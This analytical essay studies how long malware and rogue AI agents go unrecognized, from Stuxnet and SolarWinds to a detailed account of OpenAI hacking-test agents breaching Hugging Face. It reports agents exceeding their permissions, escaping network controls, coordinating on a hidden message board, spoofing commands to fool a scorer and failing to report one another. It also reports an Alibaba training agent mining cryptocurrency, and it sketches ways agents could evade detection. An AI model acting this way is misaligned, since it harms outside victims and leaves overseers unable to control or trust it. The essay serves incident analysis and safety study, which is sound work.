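A newspaper reporter learned Morris's name from sources and made it public within three days. But Morris had built no way to recall the worm, so identifying him did not help anyone stop it.

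### Stuxnet came to light because computers crashed

Stuxnet was a worm built to sabotage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Each copy contained a log of earlier infections, and Symantec, the security company that published the most detailed early analysis, used these logs to trace the worm back to 23 June 2009. VirusBlokAda, a small security company in Belarus, published the first report of it nearly a year later, on 17 June 2010.

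Stuxnet's makers had tried to limit its spread by having a copy on a USB stick delete itself after infecting three computers. Some of its files carried valid digital signatures made with stolen certificates. The worm altered the code on controllers that ran industrial machinery and hid the changes from anyone who inspected that code.

Stuxnet was discovered because, as a side effect, it crashed computers. In *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (Kaspersky, 2011), Sergey Ulasen recalls that he was working at VirusBlokAda when a customer in Iran reported computers crashing and restarting. He first suspected a Windows misconfiguration or a conflict between programs. He changed his mind when he learned that other computers on the network had the same fault, including some with freshly installed Windows. Old software could not explain crashes on a clean machine, so this detail helped the diagnosis more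 than further crash reports would have.

Luck also helped, because the Iranian security specialist who reported the fault was a friend of Ulasen's and could message him directly after ordinary technical support had failed. Once Ulasen and his colleagues understood what they had found, they contacted Microsoft and Realtek, the company whose certificate the attackers had stolen, and got no proper response from either. Ulasen then published the details. Microsoft issued its advisory on 16 July, a month after VirusBlokAda's first report. Ulasen later said that an alert from a little-known company was unlikely to reach the people who could act on it.

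Symantec's software was already detecting the worm, but until 13 July it used the generic name "Trojan Horse", which covers a vast range of unremarkable malware. That alert would have given people reason to delete the file but little reason to investigate it. Symantec did not explain how the worm could change industrial controllers until August, and by late September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers. It thought the attackers had probably finished their initial attack before anyone discovered it.

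An older version of Stuxnet stayed unrecognized for much longer. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues report in *Stuxnet 0.5* that somebody submitted a copy to a public malware-scanning service in November 2007. Symantec identified it only in early 2013, after it had been available to researchers for more than five years. It spread only through project files for Siemens engineering software. While it closed valves in the enrichment plant, it showed the operators recordings of normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) judged that the attack could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operators suspicious.

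The later versions spread by more routes. The most successful one, released in March 2010, three months before the discovery, accounts for 69% of the infections Symantec traced. This fits the idea that wider spread leads to earlier discovery, since each additional infected computer was another chance that someone like Ulasen would see a crash. The evidence is weak, though, because Symantec had recovered only some of the copies. The 2007 version also forced a crash 20 days after installation, and nobody is known to have traced one of those crashes to it.

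Malware can go unrecognized for more than five years. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes self-spreading sabotage software from 2005 that introduced small errors into engineering and physics calculations. It did not install itself where it found common security products. It also spread to neighbouring computers, so a scientist who repeated a calculation on the next machine could get the same wrong answer. Somebody uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus products, nearly a decade before the report, but even in 2026 only one product flagged it, and with limited confidence. The researchers found it by searching old collections for traces of a particular scripting language.

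### SolarWinds, and an investigation that stopped too early

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. Intruders whom the US government later linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service entered the company's systems in 2019. SolarWinds at first dated the break-in to September of that year but later found signs of activity from January. The intruders practised making small changes to Orion before they added a backdoor, a hidden way in. From late March 2020 the backdoor went out with official updates, which up to 18,000 customers installed.

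To avoid detection, the backdoor waited up to two weeks before contacting the intruders and disguised its messages as normal Orion traffic. The intruders then went further into only a small fraction of the networks open to them.

Within about two months, in late May 2020, the US Justice Department noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial copy of Orion, according to a 2023 *Wired* investigation. The department brought in the security firm Mandiant and contacted SolarWinds, whose engineers could not find a flaw in their code. The inquiry ended in July without an explanation, and the department bought Orion the following month.

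Mandiant then belonged to FireEye, another security company, which exposed the operation after being breached itself. Late in 2020, FireEye's staff noticed that someone had registered a second phone for logging in to an employee's account. They asked the employee, who knew nothing about it. Investigators traced the intrusion back to Orion, and FireEye published its findings on 13 December.

The same corporate group took part in both inquiries, so skill does not explain why the first failed and the second succeeded. The investigators in May had odd traffic from a program everyone trusted, and the supplier could find nothing wrong with the software. FireEye had a question that one person could answer with certainty. It also knew that someone had stolen its tools, which gave it a strong reason to keep looking until it found how the intruders got in.

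### Why the average intrusion looks short

These cases don't seem to fit security companies' usual statistics on dwell time, which is how long an intruder stays in a network before anyone detects it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 in 2024. An outbreak that defenders recognized in two weeks might still be small enough to contain.

But the median dwell time includes only intrusions that somebody found. If 100 intrusions begin and investigators eventually find 60, half of those within 14 days, the reported median is 14 days. After 14 days, though, they have found only 30 of the 100, and they don't reach half of all the intrusions until they find the 50th. If they never find more than 40, they never reach half. The 2007 version of Stuxnet was missing from dwell-time figures for the years it was running because nobody had recognized it yet.

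Some attackers also announce themselves. In 14% of Mandiant's 2025 cases, the victim learned of the intrusion from the attacker. The share was 44% in ransomware cases, because those attackers have to contact the victim to demand payment. These cases tend to be short, which lowers the median dwell time. A population of agents with no owner would usually have no reason to send such a message. Espionage is probably a closer comparison. Mandiant describes spies as aiming for extreme persistence, partly by working from unmonitored devices.

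Dwell time also ends too early to measure how long an outbreak goes unrecognized. It ends when the victim finds evidence of malicious activity, even if no one understands that evidence. A company could find and remove an agent within 14 days, record an ordinary break-in, and never learn that copies were running elsewhere. The company would have dealt with its own break-in successfully, but the outbreak would remain unrecognized.

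### Noise shortens the lag but not always the damage

The Morris worm inconvenienced thousands of people at once, so somebody was bound to investigate it that night. Quiet malware gives very few people a reason to look, so it goes undiscovered until an accident happens, such as a crash on a clean machine, and someone investigates instead of accepting the easy explanation.

In a simple model, malware that spreads faster can be recognized much sooner but leave far more machines to clean up. Suppose that one person, on average, correctly diagnoses a program for every 100,000 machine-days it runs, where a machine-day is one infected machine running for one day. A program that stays on 100 machines would then go unrecognized for about 1,000 days, or nearly three years. A program that starts on one machine and doubles every day would pass 100,000 machine-days on the 17th day, when it would be on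 65,536 machines. Even early recognition may not lead to removal. Researchers spotted the Conficker worm soon after its release in 2008, but it was still on many computers years later.

The invented rate in this model would not stay constant in practice. Overloaded machines raise the chance that somebody investigates, and good concealment lowers it. The cases are also a biased sample, because malware that nobody has recognized cannot appear in a history of malware. Noisy programs are hard to miss, so probably all of them are in the record and the missing cases must be mostly quiet ones. The lags for Stuxnet and SolarWinds are therefore likely to understate how long quiet programs go unrecognized.

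### What would be different about agents

AI agents need far more storage and computing power than older malware did. The main fast16 program was about 315 kilobytes, while the files of a large AI model can exceed 100 gigabytes, more than 300,000 times as much. Running the model also occupies expensive processors that somebody has to pay for. These demands are the best reason to expect defenders would notice an outbreak sooner than they noticed Stuxnet.

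A program's use of computing resources attracts attention only if it burdens someone who objects. Users caught the Morris worm because it slowed down the machines they were using. If an agent takes over a busy GPU server, the server's owner will probably complain about slow jobs within days or question the bill at the end of the month. But if the agent rents a server with its own earnings, the hosting company sees a customer who pays on time. The chance of detection on idle hardware falls somewhere in between. A worm like the Toronto one, which runs its model on only some of its hosts, would add little load to the rest.

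Agents could also adjust how noticeable they are. Morris had to choose his one-in-seven rule before release and could not correct it when it proved disastrous. Stuxnet's makers likewise set the limit of three infections in advance. An agent could check how busy a machine was and run only at night, or stop copying itself when an administrator started looking around. Nobody has shown that an agent could do this for months across a large population, and the agents that METR assessed in early 2026 were still bad at avoiding detection. One careless copy could also expose the others, though this will become less likely as models improve.

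Noticing an agent would often be easier than working out what it was. The Justice Department had identified the right server in May 2020 but still couldn't explain its unusual traffic in July. Such traffic would be even harder to explain if it came from an AI agent on a network full of legitimate agents. Even a company that holds the relevant logs can be slow to make the connection, as OpenAI was with the agents that broke into Hugging Face, although it could switch them off once it had.

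Variable behaviour would also make late discoveries harder. Years later, researchers could identify fast16 and the 2007 version of Stuxnet because the files had survived unchanged in searchable collections. An agent that writes new tools for each break-in may leave nothing so distinctive, so investigators would have to rely on records of what it did, which are easily lost. Eichin and Rochlis could not trace the source of one of the first infections at MIT because the machine that should have stored the logs was down and another log had been cut short before anyone looked. An organisation that keeps its logs for 90 days could not trace an intrusion as slow as Stuxnet's back to its start.

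## The Hugging Face breach as its victim saw it

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an AI had broken into its systems. It had responded much faster than the victims of Stuxnet or SolarWinds, finding the intruder, shutting it out and correctly identifying it as an AI within days of the break-in. The company had not identified who was behind the attack, but it wrote as though someone was.

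### What the company knew on 16 July

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attack began when the company's systems processed a malicious dataset and one of their machines ran the intruder's code. The intruder then collected login credentials and moved through several groups of internal servers over a weekend, reaching some internal datasets. When it published the disclosure, Hugging Face had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data.

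Hugging Face noticed the break-in with the help of a language model that sorts through its security records to separate real signals from daily noise. Several signals that fit together revealed the intruder. Investigators then used AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events. In hours instead of the usual days, they had a timeline, a list of the credentials the intruder had touched, and a way to tell real damage from decoy activity.

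Hugging Face concluded that an autonomous agent system had driven the attack "end to end". It described the system taking many thousands of actions across a swarm of short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The system appeared to use a harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) made for security research.

The disclosure gave little of the reasoning behind this conclusion, but later evidence supports it. Hugging Face's fuller account of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), put the number of recovered actions at about 17,600, most of which failed, as Fortune (2026) reported. Business Standard's *How OpenAI's rogue AI broke into Hugging Face* adds that investigators saw thousands of small, successive decisions. On the busiest day the intruder took 7,677 actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*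 (2026). That averages more than five a minute over 24 hours. A fixed script could keep up that pace, but it would not keep inventing new routes when the old ones failed.

The detection was less impressive than the disclosure made it sound. According to noze's summary of the July 27 account, several layers of Hugging Face's security produced signals during the attack, but nobody raised their priority, so the company did not connect them in time. One of the fixes Hugging Face listed on July 16 also suggests that alerts were escalated too slowly. Severe alerts would now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, and the intrusion had run from a Saturday to a Monday. Hugging Face still discovered the break-in itself after only about two days.

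Earlier traces went unrecognized for much longer. Reuters' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weakness 2 months before hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had apparently hijacked two Hugging Face user accounts and sent oddly formatted files to the company's servers as early as 13 May. Nobody publicly connected those files with an AI until September, when an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found signs of the activity. Researchers who reviewed the evidence thought it looked like a search for weaknesses, though they saw no sign that it had led to a breach.

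### Recognizing an AI without knowing who sent it

"We do not know which model powered the attacker's agents," Hugging Face wrote. It said they might be using either a jailbroken hosted model, which runs on its developer's servers and whose safeguards someone has bypassed, or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

Hugging Face framed both possibilities as an attacker obtaining a model and using it against the company. Its disclosure didn't mention that the agents might have escaped from a developer's own test, as they had. It also didn't mention that the agent might be ownerless, although an ownerless agent running on an open-weight model would have fitted the second description. OpenAI's agents were not ownerless, since the company could switch them off, but nobody there had told them to attack Hugging Face.

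The evidence of autonomy could not settle this, because a log of commands does not record who started the agents or what that person told them to do. Much the same 17,000 events could have come from a criminal's agents told to steal data, agents whose owner had abandoned them, or agents that had escaped from a test.

A few details did favour a test, though none strongly. Testers use security-research harnesses, but criminals can use them too. The targets were a better clue. In the July 27 account, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes at length, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym and CyberGym, two benchmarks for AI hacking. Benchmark answers would be of obvious use to an AI taking the test but of little use to an extortionist. The July 16 disclosure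 mentions only "a limited set of internal datasets", so it is unclear whether Hugging Face had seen the connection by then.

Neither of two early news articles considered that a runaway test might have caused the breach. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach*, published before anyone had named OpenAI, noted that Hugging Face had not publicly attributed the attack, then discussed the prospect of state-backed hackers and criminals building similar systems. Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breached by autonomous AI agent* (2026) accurately reported that the model was unknown. After OpenAI came forward, Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* recalled that Hugging Face had blamed "an outside agentic product", which is a fair summary of how the disclosure read.

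### Why investigators presume a person

Investigators are usually right to presume that a human is running an attack. Earlier attacks had used AI to write code and phishing emails or to automate single tasks, as Axios pointed out, and a person handled the rest. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 AI-driven intrusions is an escaped test, and that a security-research harness is five times as likely to appear in an escaped test as in a crime. Seeing the harness then raises the probability of an escaped test from 0.1% to about 0.5%. These figures are invented, but if the real ones are similar, an investigator should spend nearly all the available time looking for a criminal.

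Attribution methods also favor the assumption that a person is behind an intrusion. Investigators compare the intruder's tools, servers, targets and working hours with those of known groups. If nothing matches, they record an unknown attacker. They have no comparable procedure for concluding that no person was behind the intrusion.

Investigators had little evidence for the usual comparisons in this case. The techniques were ordinary. noze reports that the agents never set up their own command server, so investigators had no rental record to follow. The agents also worked from someone else's sandbox. According to KBC's *Firm hacked by rogue OpenAI models*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said that the attack came from various internet addresses and that the company at first had no idea where it originated.

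Criminal law also leads police investigating a break-in to look for a person who intended it, because hacking laws generally punish people who mean to break in. The security writer Bruce Schneier asked on his blog, Schneier on Security, why nobody was charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law. He pointed out that the Morris worm was also an experiment that escaped the lab. A reader replied that prosecutors had been able to prove Morris's intent, whereas OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.

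A blog comment is not legal authority, but the distinction is real. Morris wrote a program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI set its agents to attack targets inside a test. If the law has trouble with an intrusion that nobody intended, there may be no suspect for the police to find when a victim reports one.

### What the presumption cost

Hugging Face called in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement. Both steps were sensible responses to a crime, but neither the specialists nor the police could see the records of an AI company's internal tests. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* (Satter, Seetharaman and Cai) reports that the FBI had been told and the threat contained well before OpenAI noticed anything.

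OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached its data. That date comes from OpenAI's later technical report, while Wolf and other people who spoke to Satter and colleagues placed the first contact on or around 20 July. If OpenAI's date is right, the two companies were in touch for three days before either knew that they were dealing with the same agents. They found out on 20 July by comparing stolen credentials. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face then said that its own investigation had turned up the name of one of OpenAI's internal servers. Neither company has made clear when Hugging Face first saw that name, but asking OpenAI about it could have revealed the connection.

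The presumption also affects what a victim asks. A company that suspects a criminal will ask AI providers whether a customer has been misusing a model. The providers will then search their customer accounts, and here that search would have found nothing because the agents belonged to no customer. Hugging Face could have asked the major developers a broader question that covered both a criminal customer and an escaped test, such as whether any agent running on their models, including in internal tests, had contacted its systems between 11 and 13 July. Asking would have taken only a few emails, which would have been worthwhile even if the chance of an escaped test was only half a percent.

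Enquiries to the companies might not have worked. OpenAI had not yet made the connection itself, so a general enquiry could have drawn an honest but wrong denial. A specific enquiry, with times, server names and some way of matching the stolen credentials, would have been less likely to get a wrong answer, but it would have meant sending sensitive evidence to several companies during a live investigation, when one of them might have been responsible.

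Hugging Face also could not stop the attack at its source. It closed the flaws, rebuilt its machines and replaced its keys, but the test that had produced the agents kept running at OpenAI, where agents were still breaking into the company's own systems on 19 July. OpenAI began shutting the test down the next day, a week after Hugging Face had cut off its intruder. Hugging Face seems to have suffered little further harm during that week. The delay would have mattered more if the agents had been copying themselves to other companies' machines, because each victim would have cleaned up its own break-in while the source kept producing new break-ins.

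A wrong guess about who operated the attacker could have done far more harm than a delay. According to Schneier on Security, the same attack would have caused an international crisis if it had come from a Chinese company's model. Investigators who assume that someone is behind every intrusion would probably see such an accident and conclude that someone had ordered it. Hugging Face avoided this mistake by not naming the attacker.

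### Safeguards that blocked the investigation

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with leading models that AI companies offer over the internet. This meant sending them large quantities of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Hugging Face complained that the safeguards could not distinguish an incident responder from an attacker. Its first disclosure did not name the models, but noze reports that the later account identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

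The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran a compressed version on their own hardware. The intruder had encrypted much of what it sent, and a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators eventually recovered. They decoded the rest with the model's help. Running the model themselves also kept the intruder's data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

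Hugging Face has not said how long the blocked requests delayed its analysis. The delay was probably short, since the whole analysis took only hours, but few victims have the hardware and expertise to set up a large model during an emergency. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and vet such a model in advance. The SANS Internet Storm Center recommended that response teams test their commercial models on real malicious files before they need them.

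The breach added to an existing debate over whether safeguards on AI models do more harm than good. Security researchers had complained that safeguards on models such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept them from doing defensive work, according to The Indian Express' *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent*. David Sacks, an adviser to the US president, said that safety restrictions hampered American models while Chinese models had no such handicap, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026). But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

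An attacker and a responder may send a model the same malicious code, and if the model helped anyone who claimed to be a responder, attackers would make that claim too. A provider can help responders and refuse attackers only if it knows who is asking, so it has to check response teams before an incident.

The other fallback, using open-weight models, is politically awkward because a self-copying population of agents would most likely run on them too. The week after the disclosure, Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models. An effective ban would have removed the tool that Hugging Face's investigators ended up using without affecting the agents they were investigating, which ran on OpenAI's closed models.

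The blocked requests were also a clue about the attacker. An ordinary customer of a hosted model would have had to get thousands of attack commands past safeguards like the ones that stopped the investigators. That made an ordinary customer account less likely, and left a jailbreak, an open-weight model, or a developer running its own model with the safeguards turned down. Hugging Face noticed that safeguards had blocked its investigators but not the attacker, but listed only a jailbreak and an open-weight model as explanations.

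### The same mistake at Alibaba

A developer can mistake its own agent's activity for an outside attack. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by the team that built an AI agent called ROME, describes a case from the agent's training on Alibaba's cloud. The team was using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Early one morning, the team met urgently because Alibaba Cloud's firewall had flagged a burst of violations from the training servers. Something was probing the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining.

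The team at first treated this as a conventional security incident, suspecting that somebody had misconfigured the network controls or that an outsider had broken in. A break-in had ample precedent, since Trend Micro had earlier documented several criminal groups that hijacked Alibaba Cloud servers to mine cryptocurrency. Intruders commonly use hijacked computers for mining, and before this case hardly anyone would have expected a model in training to do it.

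The violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its records of the agent's activity. The suspicious traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code, and the team found in the logs that the agent itself had started the actions responsible. It had diverted some of the training processors to mining. In one case it had opened a reverse tunnel, a connection from inside the network that lets an outside computer get in past the firewall. The task instructions included neither action, and the agent did not need either to complete the tasks.

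Comparing the times of the mining with the agent's episodes was a much better test than examining the traffic more closely. An outside intruder's mining would look the same as the agent's, but the intruder would have no reason to start and stop it with the agent's episodes. If those episodes filled a tenth of the running time, the chance that five unrelated bursts of mining would all fall within them would be 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

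The team's account gives no dates, so outsiders can't tell how long the behaviour went undetected. It also doesn't identify the computer at the far end of the tunnel or say where the mined currency was to go. Either detail might have led to a person responsible, such as someone who had tampered with the training material. The team attributes the behaviour to a side effect of training, which is the most likely explanation because the alerts match the agent's actions.

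Alibaba's developers could correct their first guess because they had both the firewall alerts and the agent's logs. Hugging Face had a detailed record of what the agents did to it, but OpenAI had the records that would have explained why they did it.

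## What OpenAI saw before it linked its agents to the breach

OpenAI's staff saw signs of what its agents were doing well before the attack on Hugging Face began. An internal team noticed an agent using a hidden message board around 26 May 2026. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, about 55 days later. In between, people who received alerts investigated them and found a real cause, but underestimated how serious it was. OpenAI could have switched the agents off at any point, so the delay came from failing to recognize what they were doing.

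The table follows the sequence in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What staff saw | How they classified it | What they did | Days until the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 55 |
| 27 June | Scanning inside the research network | Activity by agents in a hacking test | Let the test continue | 23 |
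| 5 July | Tampering on a server that had failed | Compromise of that server | Rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July | 15 |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement | A supplier's breach | Asked whether OpenAI's data was affected | 3 |
| 19 July | Odd requests from internal accounts | Unexpected behaviour in a hacking test | Stopped the test | 1 |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Probably the same incident as the breach | Told Hugging Face | 0 |

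The link came nine days after the attack began on 11 July and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

### Messages that some staff had seen

The message board began in May, during training, after OpenAI gave an agent a task that depended on a file it could not reach. The agent could use a server that supplied software packages to many agents, and on 12 May it left a note there asking any other agent with the file to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own. Agents also got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, first in May and again in July.

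Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and found cases of disallowed internet access, according to OpenAI. The company has not named the team or said what it did next. The news apparently did not reach the leaders in charge of incident response. OpenAI says they still did not know about the board or its significance on 6 July.

WIRED asked OpenAI in August why the staff who knew had not told them. A spokesperson replied only that, with hindsight, the company could have responded earlier. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, had already written that the "investigative thesis of that day is wildly different from what we know now".

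Early public accounts did not mention that somebody had seen one of the message boards in May. OpenAI staff described the boards at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. Eastland's *OpenAI's models secretly joined forces months ahead of hacking Hugging Face* reported from that talk that the boards had gone undetected and that an outage in July had exposed the agents' activity. OpenAI disclosed the May sighting three weeks later.

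OpenAI's agents had been probing Hugging Face even earlier, from 13 May, but no one at the company seems to have noticed. Sydney Von Arx of the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, called the probing a "clear warning sign" in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Better monitoring might have caught it. Monitoring would not have helped with the message board, because a team had already seen the board but needed to know whom to tell and why it mattered.

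### An alert that staff traced correctly

On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the package server. The next day a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to find which services are running. Responders correctly traced the sweep to agents taking ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark, and found that the agents were using the package server as a message board and to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

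OpenAI has not published its reasons, but the alert could easily have looked harmless. The company was testing how well its models could hack, and it had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents in a hacking test would be expected to scan, so the port sweep alone was weak evidence that the run had gone wrong.

The other findings were much stronger evidence, because agents in a normal run would have had no reason to exchange messages through a package server or use it to reach other systems. The hacking test explained why the tool had raised an alert, but not what the responders found when they looked into it.

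Security teams usually look for outside intruders, so they often stop investigating suspicious activity once they trace it to the company's own test. That is enough only if the agents in the test are working as intended, and OpenAI's responders had found evidence that these agents were not.

They also seem to have missed two administrator accounts that agents had created the previous evening. OpenAI describes its staff finding an unauthorized account only when they investigated again on 5 July. The agents kept their access for another week.

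### One server, repaired

Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the package server and it stopped working. As with the Morris worm, excess traffic exposed activity that had gone unnoticed. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 5 July, and that evening (UTC), responders restoring the server noticed unusual activity and opened a security incident.

WIRED pointed out that OpenAI had never explained why the alert came a day after the outage. The company's table of events suggests a partial answer, since the responders found the unusual activity while recovering the server. Until then, they may have taken the outage for an ordinary breakdown.

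The investigators found an unauthorized user, unauthorized storage areas and extra programs that could run commands. They concluded that the server was compromised at administrator level. They took it offline, preserved its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator access. On 6 July OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops the server software, and hacking tests resumed the next day.

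This would have been a good response to a break-in by an outsider who relied on that flaw. But the agents still had tasks they could not complete, and they looked for another way around the problem. They reached the internet again about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. By that afternoon they had also started a new message board.

Deleting the old message board could not undo what a model had learned while the board existed. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the "highly persistent" model behind most of the breach began training on 11 June, when agents were already leaving messages on the server. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded agents for improvising ways to communicate with each other, and thinks this probably made them more likely to think of a message board in July.

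The responders on 27 June had already identified the board. If the leaders handling the July incident did not know about it, the finding had not reached them in the eight days since. They could also have found the messages in the storage they had preserved. The messages would have shown many agents cooperating to get around restrictions, which is a different problem from a flaw in one server.

### 1,200 agents and no alert

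OpenAI describes no further security alert until 19 July. During those two weeks its agents formed a much larger group and attacked another company.

The best independent evidence on the scale comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. It reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 8 July. More than 50 found the main board within a few hours of its first message. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 had taken part, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

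Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the main part of the attack soon joined it, Wijk and colleagues found. Activity then fell on 12 July as many runs ended, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators had identified. The attack had also done little to help the agents with their original aim of fooling the benchmark's automated scorer. OpenAI had not yet noticed anything, so the attack waned without the company intervening. A population of agents that could keep itself running would not be limited by runs ending in this way.

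Any of the 1,200 agents could have warned OpenAI, but investigators found only a handful that considered it and none that did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Many of the agents recognized that attacking outside companies was not part of their assignment. A company therefore cannot count on one agent in a large group to report the others, even when the agents know they are breaking the rules.

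Investigators should also treat the agents' own records with some caution. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small-scale "spoofing", in which an agent disguised which command it had run. The agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than human investigators. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. Future investigators would be safer comparing transcripts with logs that the agents cannot edit.

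The METR and Redwood investigation provides almost no evidence on why OpenAI took so long to recognize the problem. It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. It excluded the events in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation process. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. They acknowledge that wanting companies to invite outsiders in again influenced some of their edits, but they stand by their conclusions.

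The evidence for what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The company had little reason to invent the embarrassing observations of 26 May and 27 June, so those are probably true. We can be less confident that the list is complete. *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) claims that OpenAI also knew before the breach about agents leaving messages on a German wiki, and that it kept that episode outside the investigators' scope.

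### How the credentials matched

When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July, or a day earlier by Willison's timeline, it had good reason to ask whether its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face had described an autonomous attacker that appeared to use software made for security research. OpenAI had run a large hacking test the same weekend as the attack, about a week after its staff discovered that one of its servers had been under unauthorized control.

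OpenAI could have checked whether its test agents were involved in the breach without accusing anyone. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet at all, so staff could have searched the test environment's outgoing traffic for connections to Hugging Face. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that anyone did this on 17 July.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests from accounts associated with the package server. This alert eventually led OpenAI to link its agents to the breach, but the company had no reason yet to connect the requests with Hugging Face. Investigators traced the activity to another ExploitGym run, and this time they began stopping the test, at 17:37. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

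The investigation led to an account on an outside storage service where the agents had been keeping files, including Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials, and Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own breach. The agents therefore held credentials that Hugging Face's attacker had taken.

The matching credential was strong evidence, but not quite proof. Two thieves could hold the same credential if both had found it in a public leak, and OpenAI's agents had collected 14 Hugging Face users' credentials from a public dataset. OpenAI writes only that the match meant the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Hugging Face then reported that its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. An unrelated attacker would have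 been very unlikely to leave all three traces.

The companies made the connection almost by accident, while OpenAI was trying to protect Hugging Face from a theft OpenAI thought it had just discovered. If Hugging Face had not noticed its own breach, it would have replaced the credentials and perhaps investigated, but it could not have told OpenAI that it already knew about the attack.

### Ten days to shut everything down

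OpenAI publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July, before it had finished shutting down the models. Its report's table of events dates the first stopped runs to 19 July, while the introduction dates the first containment measures to 20 July. On 20 July, responders blocked all ExploitGym runs. They also disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created.

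By 23 July staff had reported that everything using the experimental model family was shut down. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and of models derived from it, which suggests the earlier report covered less than it seemed to. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic. This completed the shutdown of the family, ten days after the first runs stopped.

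OpenAI owned the machines, had the records and could order its staff to help, yet it overlooked a copy that was not very active. Stopping particular agents also did not end the access they had gained. On 19 July, agents running on a different model used material earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to the package server. Responders to an ownerless outbreak would face both problems on machines they did not control.

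### What the evidence of each day justified

OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". Jake Williams of the security firm Hunter Strategy asked WIRED why OpenAI had not been watching these tests closely if it had signs that agents were attacking the package server. In *What Happened*, Mowshowitz called it "utterly insane" to let the models continue after the July outage.

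These judgments are made with hindsight about which alerts mattered. OpenAI has not published how many other alerts its staff traced to tests that spring, or how many turned out not to matter. Its agents often cheat on tasks, usually by looking up answers on public websites, so a rule that stopped a run at every sign of cheating might have stopped most runs. A fair test is whether the facts available on a given day were already abnormal for that kind of run.

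On 26 May the facts justified closing the route to the internet and telling the security team. The forbidden internet access meant that a safety control had failed, which was worth reporting whatever the agents were trying to do. The case for stopping training was weaker because, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, the team had seen only one agent using the board, and the agents' aim of finding missing files looked harmless.

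The evidence of 27 June justified stopping the run. Responders knew at the time that agents were communicating outside any approved channel and moving through the network, with safeguards turned down, in a test designed to bring out their hacking ability. A pause would also have been a small disruption compared with the risk, and OpenAI interrupted its hacking tests a week later anyway.

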